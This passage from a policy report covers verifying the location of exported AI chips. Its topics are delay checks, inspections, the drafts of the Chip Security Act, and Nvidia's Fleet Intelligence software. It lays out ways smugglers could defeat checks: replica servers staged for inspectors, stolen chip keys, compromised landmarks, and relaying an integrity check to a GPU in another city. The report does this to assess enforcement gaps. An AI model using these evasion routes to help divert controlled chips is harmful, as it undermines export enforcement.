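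BIS relies on customer checks to enforce all this. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier must ask whether the data centre's customers are Chinese-owned and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A delay check can't show who owns a customer, but it could help regulators establish how many chips a site holds. A site with only 500 H100s, for example, could not exceed the limit by itself. Before the rule came out, Avellar and Grunewald proposed that auditors go through cloud providers' logs and bills to find out what each customer used. They thought providers would also have to share information with one another for a cap to work.

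The rule may have two serious weaknesses. First, it controls exports and transfers abroad, so ChinaTalk warns that Chinese firms could rent chips in the suburbs of Washington instead of Johor. Second, its legal basis may be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority. BIS had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed Congress to give it the power to regulate renting. It now maintains that the 2023 wording prohibited the practice all along, a claim that *BIS Buys a New Toaster* treats as sleight of hand.

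The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access that threatens national security or foreign policy. It had not become law by early December 2026. According to The Standard, several lawmakers then wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill along with other chip proposals. If a court ruled that BIS had exceeded its powers in November, the act would provide the missing authority.

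### Stolen keys, compromised landmarks and manipulated networks

Even where delay checks apply, their most serious weakness is that someone could steal a chip's secret key. Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored secret. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of GPUs it had measured before, but only in small-scale tests. It would take much larger tests to show whether the method can tell apart 100,000 chips of the same model and whether someone could imitate a fingerprint.

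An adversary who controls a landmark can make it report false times, although other landmarks in the region can reveal the false times. Avellar and Grunewald would let the chipmakers run the landmarks, which is convenient, but a single security failure at Nvidia could then affect every landmark that checks Nvidia's chips.

Someone could also manipulate the network between the chip and the landmark. This is a danger only if it speeds up the reply, because a slower reply makes the chip look more suspicious. Avellar and Grunewald recommend the kind of registry that Brass and Aarne proposed, with a dense network of landmarks near the countries where the risk is highest. They don't claim that these measures would stop everyone, but they think a check is worth having if it makes smuggling more expensive.

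### How the other methods rate

Avellar and Grunewald rated ten ways to verify exports that the government could introduce within about a year. They considered how each would hold up against well-funded buyers with links to a state, companies that buy through shell companies, and brokers who exist mainly to resell chips to forbidden destinations. A "high" rating means that all of these would find the method difficult to evade. "Medium" means that a sophisticated actor could get around it, and "low" means that an adversary with moderate resources could do so alone. Six of the ten methods concern location:

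| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the owner | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay check | High | Not invasive | Novel |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Established |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Novel |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | Relatively established |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established |
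| Document tracing | Low | Not invasive | Relatively established |

These ratings are the judgement of Avellar and Grunewald, who ran no tests. Their "high" rating for delay checks is hard to reconcile with their warning about shipping and storage, and makes most sense for chips that are already installed and connected. The other five methods can all be used on a chip that is still in its box.

Company certification, in which a firm swears that its chips are where they should be, is not among the ten. Infobae reports that the Chip Security Act would accept it. A smuggler can easily provide a false certificate, as Aperia's alleged lies to server makers in the Singapore case suggest. But those alleged lies are also the basis of the fraud charges. A sworn statement is poor evidence of where a chip is, and is mainly useful because prosecutors can bring charges if it is false.

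In document tracing, an auditor picks chips at random and follows them through contracts, shipping papers, carrier tracking data and warehouse records. Only these records cover the journey itself, which a delay check misses. But people can forge them, and the trail becomes impractical to follow once a chip passes to foreign resellers. Avellar and Grunewald think the method is mainly useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden customers.

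### How to stage an inspection

In an on-site inspection, BIS or an accredited auditor visits a data centre, checks the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and compares them with the owner's records. Replica servers can defeat this check. In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors allege that the conspirators set up replicas after shipping the real servers to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. The replicas carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, so an inspector who counted the machines and read the stickers would have found nothing missing.

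Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the company name its representatives in advance, so that inspectors can check who they are meeting, and that inspectors examine the labels and make sure the equipment runs. A stronger test, which they mention in a note, is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity by attestation. A replica would fail because it has no key. The test needs no landmark because the inspector is standing next to the chip. It takes longer than reading a label, so they would use serial numbers for screening and attestation for confirmation.

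Inspectors also need to know what they should find. BIS has records of what exporters shipped to a buyer, but these don't show what is in the building now. The ordinary record-keeping rules don't require owners to keep inventory logs. BIS required such logs from data centres it had approved in advance as "validated end users". The November rule abolished that programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

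Even a good inspection covers only the places inspectors know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned this in Iraq, where it failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme partly because it relied on checking individual facilities. It now looks at a country's nuclear activities as a whole. Avellar and Grunewald conclude from this that inspections of AI chips should also be part of a wider system.

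### Video and return requests

Video lets an inspector check the servers without travelling to them. Fixed cameras can watch the servers continuously, as the atomic agency's cameras do with nuclear material, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. In either case, the owner could replace the real footage with video that AI generates in real time. To make this harder, Avellar and Grunewald would have the auditor control the encrypted video stream and make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. For fixed cameras, they recommend models that sign their footage with a built-in key, each placed within view of another camera. Even with these precautions, the method gets only a "medium" rating.

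In a return request, BIS picks a chip by its serial number and gives the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The owner can meet that deadline if the chip is in Malaysia, but probably not if it is in China. The owner can't send a picture or document instead, but staff would have to check that nobody had put the requested chip's label on a different one. BIS would need a registry of who owns which chip, and the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

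They don't expect return requests to burden owners much, because data centres already replace chips that fail. A study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. Whether the extra work is small by comparison depends on how many chips BIS would have to request.

### How many chips need checking?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that smugglers have diverted 1% of a large number of registered chips, and that BIS checks 300 at random. Each pick has a 99% chance of being an honest chip, so the chance that all 300 are honest is

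0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

BIS therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one diverted chip. Making 300 checks works about as well for a million chips as for 100,000, but the odds depend heavily on the share of chips diverted. If that share were 0.1%, 300 checks would find a diverted chip only 26% of the time, and BIS would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

The burden of 300 return requests depends on how many chips there are. Among a million chips, owners would already replace about 4,500 a year, so the requests would add only 7%. Among 100,000 chips, they would replace about 450, so the requests would add two-thirds.

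The calculation also assumes that checking a diverted chip always exposes it. If staging fooled inspectors half the time, their chance of success with 300 checks would fall to 78%.

Inspectors also can't easily pick chips at random from everywhere, because they have to visit buildings. Suppose 100 data centres hold the same number of chips each, and one has sent all of its chips to China, so the diverted share is again 1%. An inspector who checks 30 chips at each of ten data centres has also checked 300, but has only a 10% chance of having visited the one that diverted its chips. BIS can send return requests to all 100 without anyone travelling, and landmarks can send messages to all of them.

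Delay checks don't need sampling, because landmarks can check every chip every week. Their main limit is false alarms from chips that are where they should be but fail the check. Suppose 0.1% of 100,000 such chips fail to respond each week. That would produce 100 false alarms a week, and if each took one person a day to resolve, the work would occupy 20 people full-time.

How likely an alarm is to be genuine depends on how many chips are missing. If smugglers had diverted 1,000 chips and none of them answered, there would be 1,100 alarms in the first week, including 100 false ones, so ten out of eleven would be genuine. If they had diverted only ten chips, there would be 110 alarms, including the same 100 false ones, and only one in eleven would be genuine.

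Repeating the check can remove many of the false alarms. If failures were independent, a chip that was where it should be would fail in two given consecutive weeks only once in a million cases. But a wrong firewall setting could block the checks at a whole data centre until someone corrected it, so many of the same chips would fail again. One phone call to the data centre might then be enough to explain hundreds of alarms, though.

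The 0.1% is an assumption, and the true figure would depend heavily on the landmarks and the cut-off. Brass and Aarne thought more than half of honest chips might fail the stricter limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum. That could produce more than 50,000 alarms.

### What it would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that delay checks would cost under $1 million for firmware development and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the highest figure is less than 3% of the budget that the Trump administration has requested for BIS, and the chipmakers would pay it if they ran the network. Avellar and Grunewald cite Brass and Aarne for both figures, but IAPS's summary of Brass and Aarne's 2024 proposal gives a lower one, less than $1 million to set up and maintain a software-only system for several years. The size of the network may explain part of the difference.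 Brass and Aarne had only several dozen landmarks in mind, while AI Frontiers gives an upper limit of 500, at which the higher estimate comes to between $5,000 and $25,000 per landmark each year.

Besides firmware and landmarks, delay checks require paying people to follow up on alarms. With a million chips and the failure rate assumed above, the follow-up would take about 200 people, who could easily cost more than the landmarks.

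The most direct comparison of delay checks with inspections is in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report on using location verification to enforce export controls. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote it at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. According to CSET's *export controls* page, they found that delay checks and physical inspections were the two best methods, and a separate cost-benefit analysis showed that delay checks were more cost-effective. They concluded that the most effective system would probably combine delay checks with a small number of inspections. Avellar and Grunewald also favour delay checks as the first line of detection, with occasional video inspections and with visits kept for high-risk exports and suspicious results. Inspectors could then spend most of their time at data centres where chips had stopped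 responding or that had no internet connection.

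## What would the Chip Security Act require, and how far has it got?

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required location verification for every exported AI chip. In March 2026 a House committee rewrote the bill so that the Commerce Department could accept audits or company certificates instead. The bill would not require the combination of delay checks and inspections that the CSET researchers recommend. Supporters and critics don't always say which version they mean, and a statement that was accurate in 2025 may be wrong about the current text.

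### The bill as introduced

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Senate version, S. 1705, on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the House companion, H.R. 3447, a week later. The House bill had four Republican and four Democratic sponsors, including Foster (U.S. House, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on AI chips before anyone exported them, sent them from one foreign country to another, or transferred them within a foreign country. The bill covered chips and computers in the export categories for advanced AI hardware, including products made for other purposes.

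The bill defined a chip security mechanism very broadly, to include any software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure. Only the words "location verification" in the main requirement narrowed this. The bill didn't name delay checks or any other method, and Commerce could have chosen any that was "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law.

Within the same 180 days, Commerce would have had to make licence holders report any credible information that a chip was not at the location on its licence application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. Within a year, Commerce and the Defense Department would have had to assess whether chips needed stronger mechanisms. They would have studied ways to check what a chip was computing and to change how an illegally acquired chip works. If the Secretary found any of the stronger mechanisms appropriate, Commerce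 would have had two years to require them.

### How audits and certificates came in

Huizenga and his colleagues began loosening the bill within months. A July 2025 draft posted by the U.S. House Rules Committee gave periodic on-site audits as an example of a chip security mechanism. A fuller draft followed on 29 August, when Huizenga prepared to attach the bill to that year's defence bill. That draft, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days and added company certificates and "ping-based" location verification (a delay check) as examples.

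That draft was visibly unfinished. It contained a bracketed question about what record Commerce was supposed to keep, and it would have given Commerce two years to finish assessing stronger mechanisms but only one year to report the results to Congress. The August draft still required a mechanism that "permits location verification", however, so an audit would have counted only if it established where the chips were.

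The House Foreign Affairs Committee dropped that condition on 26 March 2026. Its substitute, which replaces the full original text, requires a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Rehman (2026) quotes this clause in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and points out that Commerce would decide which kind of mechanism to use. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, summarised the options in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) as on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. A legal attestation is a company's formal statement, not a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity.

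Under Huizenga's amendment of 28 June 2026 (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), an American company or its subsidiary may certify that all its chips are accounted for if Commerce accepts that it keeps continuous and secure control of them, including during repair and disposal. Microsoft could presumably do this for a data centre it runs in Malaysia. A Singaporean reseller could do so only if the Secretary decided it was reliable, and it isn't clear that such a company would also have to keep continuous control of its chips.

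A certificate of this kind is better evidence than a buyer's promise. Prosecutors have mainly brought smuggling cases involving shell companies, brokers and resellers rather than American cloud companies that run their own data centres. But the certificate comes from the company whose compliance is in question, and the amendment does not require anyone else to inspect the chips.

The table compares the main versions:

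| | Introduced, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Chips and computers in the advanced AI export categories | Advanced AI chips | Similar categories, but only data-centre products; CPUs and network switches excluded |
| Accepted mechanisms | Any technical or physical measure that implements location verification | Audits, company certificates, delay checks or others that Commerce accepts | The same options |
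| Deadline for first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reporting of diversion or tampering | Mandatory ("shall") | Mandatory ("shall") | Optional ("may") |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms | "Shall", if the Secretary finds them appropriate | "May" | "May" |
| Record of each chip's location and user | "May" | "May" | "May" |

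### From "where is it?" to "is it in China?"

The change from location to diversion also narrows which moves the law covers. If a company had a licence for Blackwell chips in Kuala Lumpur and moved them to Jakarta without permission, the 2025 wording would have required a licence holder who learned of the move to report it, because the chips were no longer at the place on the application. The 2026 wording concerns only "destinations of concern", which Huizenga's amendment defines as countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that the Secretary adds. Unless the Secretary added Indonesia, a mechanism would satisfy the law if it showed that the chips were not in China or another listed country.

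This narrower question is also the one Brass and Aarne thought delay checks could answer reliably. The committee gave up information that would help enforce the licence rules BIS introduced for Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries in November 2026, but it set a test that existing methods have a reasonable chance of passing.

The March 2026 wording was stricter than the original in one respect. The 2025 bill required a report only when a licence holder had credible information that something was wrong. The committee's version would require companies to report if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip had not been diverted, even if there was no evidence that the chip had moved.

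Three months later, Huizenga's amendment let Commerce decide whether to impose this duty. The final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, so Commerce could require companies to check their chips without requiring them to tell BIS when a check failed. Of all the changes between March and June, this one could do the most damage to enforcement, because BIS may never learn that it has something to investigate.

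The June amendment also ties the main requirement to Commerce's own advice. The committee's version told the Secretary to require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The amendment replaces that with "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that the Secretary sends to Congress. If Commerce recommended very little, it would only have to require very little. The amendment also applies a provision of the 2018 export-control law that exempts most such decisions from court review, so outsiders could do little to challenge weak requirements.

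The amendment lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by company. Commerce could demand delay checks on chips that resellers send to Malaysia while accepting certificates from American cloud companies. It could add inspections for data centres not connected to the internet. Together, these measures would come close to the combination that both CSET and Avellar and Grunewald favour, but Commerce could instead accept periodic audits everywhere.

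No version of the bill deals well with chips that a smuggler buys inside the United States, as Hao Global did from a supplier in North Carolina. Exporting a chip triggers the duty to secure it, and Huizenga's amendment states that the requirements don't apply to chips in the United States. The supplier would therefore not have had to add a security mechanism, and a smuggler would have had no reason to add one. The gap would shrink if chipmakers put the same firmware on every chip they sold.

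### Deadlines and staff

If the president signed Huizenga's version on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to start assessing possible mechanisms that day. It would have to report to Congress within 210 days, by 29 July 2027, propose rules within 270 days, by 27 September, and issue the final rule within a year of signing. Commerce would then have 95 days after proposing the rules to collect and act on comments from chipmakers, data centres and foreign governments.

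Rehman, who says they have no legal experience, considers these deadlines far too long given how fast AI is advancing. Rehman also warns that stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after enactment, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to require them. Under the 2025 bill, the same steps could have taken three years. As Rehman acknowledges, the deadlines are upper limits, and Commerce could finish sooner.

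The change from "shall" to "may" for stronger mechanisms is smaller than it looks, because even the 2025 bill required a mechanism only if the Secretary first decided that it was appropriate. A reluctant Secretary could have avoided the duty by deciding that none was. Under the later wording, the Secretary could legally find a mechanism appropriate and still not require it, though that would be more awkward to explain to Congress.

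All versions of the bill limit the first requirement to techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. Read literally, this would mean that a rule taking effect at the end of 2027 could use only methods available at the end of 2026. A delay check that became reliable between those dates would have to go through the slower process for stronger mechanisms, unless Commerce interpreted the phrase broadly.

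CBO expects the committee's version to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff at BIS, at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write the rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. CBO does not list following up on failed checks among their tasks, although false alarms from 100,000 chips could alone occupy 20 people. Companies would probably do much of the follow-up before a report was due, but BIS would then depend on their explanations.

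### The path through Congress

BIS was wary of the idea before Congress took it up. Alan Estevez, who ran the agency under President Biden, told reporters in March 2024 that there was "no technological silver bullet" and that someone would have to show a method worked before BIS tried to mandate it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports* (2024). His remark suggests that BIS thought it could impose such a rule without a new law. If BIS was right, the Act would mainly turn an existing power into a duty.

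Foster announced his own plan in early May 2025, shortly before the bill appeared. He told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Cotton and Huizenga bills would require tracking but leave measures like blocking startup for Commerce to study.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave location verification some support. It recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices work with industry to explore using location features on advanced chips to make sure they were not in countries of concern, but it did not recommend requiring those features. The House committee's later wording is similar in that it also concerns whether a chip is in a forbidden country, not its exact location.

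The main strategy became attaching the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence bill that Congress passes every year. Members often use it to pass proposals that might never get their own vote. The August 2025 draft was meant for the fiscal year 2026 NDAA, but the Chip Security Act did not become law that way.

The Super Micro indictment gave the bill new urgency. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took it up the following week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee approved it 42 to 0, as Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, praised the bill for "implementing location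 verification". However, the approved version allowed location verification but no longer required it.

Huizenga then wrote his June amendment for the fiscal 2027 defence bill, which the House passed 219 to 206 on 22 July. The House probably left the amendment out. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* does not mention chip security among the bill's technology provisions, and in November House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries referred only to chip provisions in the Senate's version.

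Senators were expected to add the Chip Security Act to their defence bill through the manager's amendment, a package of changes put together by the senators in charge of a bill. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news item from 15 July that cites several unnamed sources, reported that the package would include the Act and two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over chip sales to countries such as China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict their sales of chipmaking equipment. On 14 July, a vote to open debate on the defence bill failed, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, because Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost.

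By 11 November, the Senate version contained all three chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). That version was probably a negotiating text, not a bill the full Senate had passed, since *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version as late as 15 October.

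It is also unclear which wording of the Chip Security Act the senators were negotiating. According to the July news item, the act would require businesses to track their chips abroad. That fits the 2025 bill best, but journalists could easily describe either version that way. The wording matters because a defence bill with S. 1705's original language would require location verification within 180 days, while one with Huizenga's language might not require it at all.

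The bill's prospects improved in the autumn. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final defence bill. Foster wrote that it was "time to get it across the finish line". The White House had given technical advice on the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts but, by 11 November, had not endorsed either of them or the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times.

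On 3 December 2026, the day Huang testified, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the Chip Security Act. His support matters because the Senate referred S. 1705 to his committee in May 2025, and leaders negotiating a defence bill normally seek the agreement of the responsible committee before they add an outside proposal. The Act was still not law on 4 December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, S. 1705 and H.R. 3447 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

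### Arguments over the wording

Supporters argue that export controls are easy to evade without checks. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed the bill on 25 March as a way to make the controls more effective and keep advanced chips from China. Its summary described the bill as requiring chip manufacturers to adopt technical measures. The version introduced in 2025 did require them, but on 26 March the committee voted for a text that Commerce could carry out with audits alone.

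The sponsors also present the Act as a way to sell more chips. S. 1705 includes a statement that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export rules and larger shipments to partner countries. A buyer in Malaysia might accept regular checks if they led to faster licences. But every version of the bill calls only for recommendations on loosening the controls, and none requires BIS to act on them. Buyers would have to accept the checks before knowing whether licences would become easier to get.

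Industry's main objection is that the checks may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, calls the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). That describes delay checks fairly well, since nobody has published the results of a test on signed replies from installed H100s, but audits have been in use for a long time. Huizenga's amendment also doesn't require any location check that needs physical changes to a chip, and it has Commerce study feasibility before writing the rules. This largely meets the condition that Estevez set in 2024.

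Townhall's contributor, a former congressman, fears more broadly that buyers of AI chips will turn to foreign suppliers, as satellite buyers did. In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, which freed buyers from the rules. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

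The 1998 law is a useful but imperfect comparison, because it moved satellites into a stricter legal category, while the Chip Security Act would add a condition to exports of chips that BIS already controls. Huawei's sales in China are also weak evidence of whether a data centre in Johor would give up Nvidia chips to avoid an audit. There is still a real risk that customers in friendly countries would switch to Chinese suppliers, since the Act would also apply to chips sold there and a Chinese supplier wouldn't require American checks.

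Huizenga's amendment tries to address this by letting the Secretary waive any of its requirements. The Secretary would first have to find that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that other export powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. These conditions are demanding, but the Secretary alone would judge whether they had been met, after consulting three other departments.

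Rehman argues that the Act is too weak. It refers to "periodic" audits, which owners could prepare for if they knew when to expect them. The Super Micro case shows the risk, since prosecutors say the conspirators had time to set up replica servers. Commerce could still write rules for surprise visits, and a critic could argue that an easily staged audit does not allow "reliable verification". But Congress could make this explicit by adding the word "unannounced".

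Rehman also thinks Commerce should have to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, which all versions of the bill only permit. Rehman argues that the record would help with enforcement now and could help verify a treaty later. However, Commerce would know only about chips reported to it, and not about any that smugglers had already moved.

### A licence to operate

Foster wants a stricter bill than the Act, under which a chip would not start without a valid export licence. The Act would only help officials discover that a chip had gone missing. The licence requirement is the second half of the plan he described in May 2025.

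One way to do this would be to give each chip a digital permission that expires, say, every three months. The chip would check the issuer's signature and stop working if nobody renewed the permission. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would then run only until its permission expired. The issuer could refuse to renew permissions for chips that had failed a location check, without having to find them. This would remove the smuggler's main advantage under a delay check, which is that a chip that doesn't respond keeps working.

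Licensing would also make mistakes much more harmful. If a legitimate chip failed a check under a system that only tracked chips, someone would ask its owner questions, while a licensing system might shut the chip down. Whoever held the key that signs the permissions could switch off data centres in other countries, and a thief who stole it could issue permissions for smuggled chips. Smugglers would also have a strong reason to attack the part of the chip that enforces the limit.

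The Act has moved away from the idea of an operating licence. The 2025 bill would have had Commerce study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, which could have included such a licence. Huizenga's amendment removes that item and states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing stops a chip from working outside a set area. The amendment would not forbid Commerce to use other powers for this purpose, but Foster would need a separate law to make an operating licence compulsory. Chipmakers have objected to kill switches even more strongly than to tracking.

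## How have Nvidia and the rest of the chip industry responded?

In August 2025 Nvidia argued publicly against putting kill switches in its chips. In November 2026 it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its location software. This is consistent with its earlier position, because the software can't switch a chip off. Its position on smuggling changed more, from denying in 2025 that anyone was diverting its chips to telling some customers a year later to prove that they weren't. The industry's main trade association opposed the Chip Security Act.

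### Nvidia's case against backdoors

In 2025 Huang said more than once that he had seen no evidence of diversion, and Nvidia maintained that it could not track its products after selling them. Some policymakers went further than tracking and suggested that exported chips should have a kill switch in case someone misused them. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It argued that hackers could exploit the switches and that they would create other weaknesses. China's cybersecurity regulator has also questioned the company about possible backdoors, so Nvidia had to reassure its Chinese customers too.

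This is a strong argument against something like Foster's operating licence, but a much weaker one against a delay check, which gives the landmark no control over the chip. New firmware for location checks could contain mistakes that hackers exploit, but so could any other firmware update.

### An optional tool

In December 2025, news reports said Nvidia had been privately demonstrating software that could estimate where a chip was. TRT World described it as an optional update that customers would install. An Nvidia official said the software would use the chips' confidential-computing functions and measure delays in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs. It would work first on Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was looking for ways to support two older generations, Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200) and Ampere.

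In its announcement, Nvidia presented the software as a maintenance tool, an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help data centres find overheating chips, power spikes and failing parts. It did not mention smuggling or export rules. Nvidia also said its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology", which does not rule out tracking them by software. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not confirm whether it would help against smuggling.

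Nvidia had a sensible commercial reason to market the software this way, since data centres benefit from software that finds failing GPUs but gain very little from software that only helps BIS. But the tool is voluntary, a weakness that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out at the time. A company that plans to send its servers to Shenzhen won't install it, so the tool mostly confirms the location of chips that nobody suspected of being smuggled.

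### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia has since released the software for general use, free of charge, under the name Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends data to a service that Nvidia hosts. According to the description that Nvidia (2026) published with the code, the agent monitors the GPUs' temperature, power use, workload and errors, as well as the server's processor, memory, disks, network and drivers. The customer sees the results on a web dashboard. The agent is read-only, so it can't change a server's settings, and customers can read its source code to check what it sends.

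The most useful feature for export enforcement is a daily integrity check. According to Nvidia, the agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and settings, which the GPU signs with a certificate that depends on Nvidia's root of trust. The agent forwards the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with the values expected for an untampered chip and reports a pass or a fail. A replica server like those prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case would fail because it has no key to sign with.

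The agent runs on five generations of data-centre GPU, from Ampere to the new Rubin, according to Nvidia's *Usage* guide. But when Nvidia released the service, it offered attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An H100 or H200 can therefore appear in the inventory without cryptographic proof that it is there. Hao Global bought these models, and approved Chinese customers may now buy the H200. For these chips, Nvidia relies on a program that runs on the owner's computer. The owner could alter that program to report GPUs that the server doesn't contain.

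The limit may not be permanent, since the H100 prototype has already run a basic delay check. Nvidia's interest in supporting Hopper also suggests it thought the work was possible.

### Where the location comes from

Part of the location information in Fleet Intelligence comes from the customer. Customers can sort servers into "compute zones", which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines as groups of machines in similar places, such as data centres or countries. In current versions the agent sends the zone's name to the service, according to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide. The customer chooses that name when enrolling the server and can change or delete it later. If someone types "Kuala Lumpur" on a server in Shenzhen, the dashboard will put it in the Kuala Lumpur zone. Because customers choose these labels, they aren't evidence that the software can detect where a chip is, though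 Tom's Hardware took them as a sign that it could.

The service also has a separate location field. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes mention that the field was recently renamed from "geoLocation" to "location", but don't explain how the service determines the location. The best available explanation is still the Nvidia official's December 2025 statement about communication delays to Nvidia's servers. The official claimed only the precision of ordinary internet geolocation, and TechInformed described the aim as estimating which country a chip is in. That would usually be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it would be less reliable for telling Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, and it couldn't identify a building.

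A more serious uncertainty is which machine Nvidia times. The release notes list the location and the integrity check separately, and nothing in them shows that the GPU signs the message Nvidia times. If Nvidia only times its connection to the agent, a smuggler could leave a server in Kuala Lumpur and have it forward the daily integrity check to a GPU in Shenzhen. The GPU would return a genuine signature, and the delay would still indicate a location in Malaysia.

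This trick fails if the GPU has to sign every timed message, and Nvidia already has most of what it needs to require that. Blackwell chips can sign messages, Nvidia runs the servers, and the agent stores an address for fetching a one-time random number. An outside test could show whether the trick works by placing the agent and the GPU in different cities and checking which location the service reports.

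### Who sees the data, and what happens if the owner removes the agent

The customer's staff log in to Nvidia's cloud portal to see the data, which Nvidia stores on its own systems. In the version that the older user guide covers, Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change that period. Nvidia also collects anonymous fault information from all its customers to help predict failures.

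BIS would see the records during an audit. To make them harder to forge, Nvidia added signed reports in version 1.5. A customer can request an inventory as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature, which shows that the report came from Nvidia's service and hasn't been edited since, but not that its labels are accurate. Customers can also limit a report to particular zones or groups of machines, so an auditor would have to ask what they had left out.

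An owner can stop the agent from sending data to Nvidia with a single command, "unenroll", which deletes the agent's credentials but leaves the GPU working. Owners may have ordinary reasons to do this, such as retiring a server or fixing a fault.

The owner can't easily hide that a machine has stopped reporting, however. The service shows when it last heard from each machine. Customers can set it to remove machines that have been offline for a certain period, but it keeps a list of them and still includes them in inventory reports. The reports give the date each server was enrolled and, if it was removed, the date of removal. If 500 GPUs in Johor stopped reporting in March, an auditor could see this and ask to inspect them.

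A server that never enrolled leaves no such gap. To notice it, Nvidia or BIS would have to compare the service's inventory with a list of the chips each customer bought, which is difficult once servers pass through distributors and small resellers. The agent can also save its readings to a file at sites without a network connection. That would help with maintenance, but Nvidia couldn't use the file for a delay check because it has no round-trip time.

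### Feasible in private, "potentially infeasible" in public

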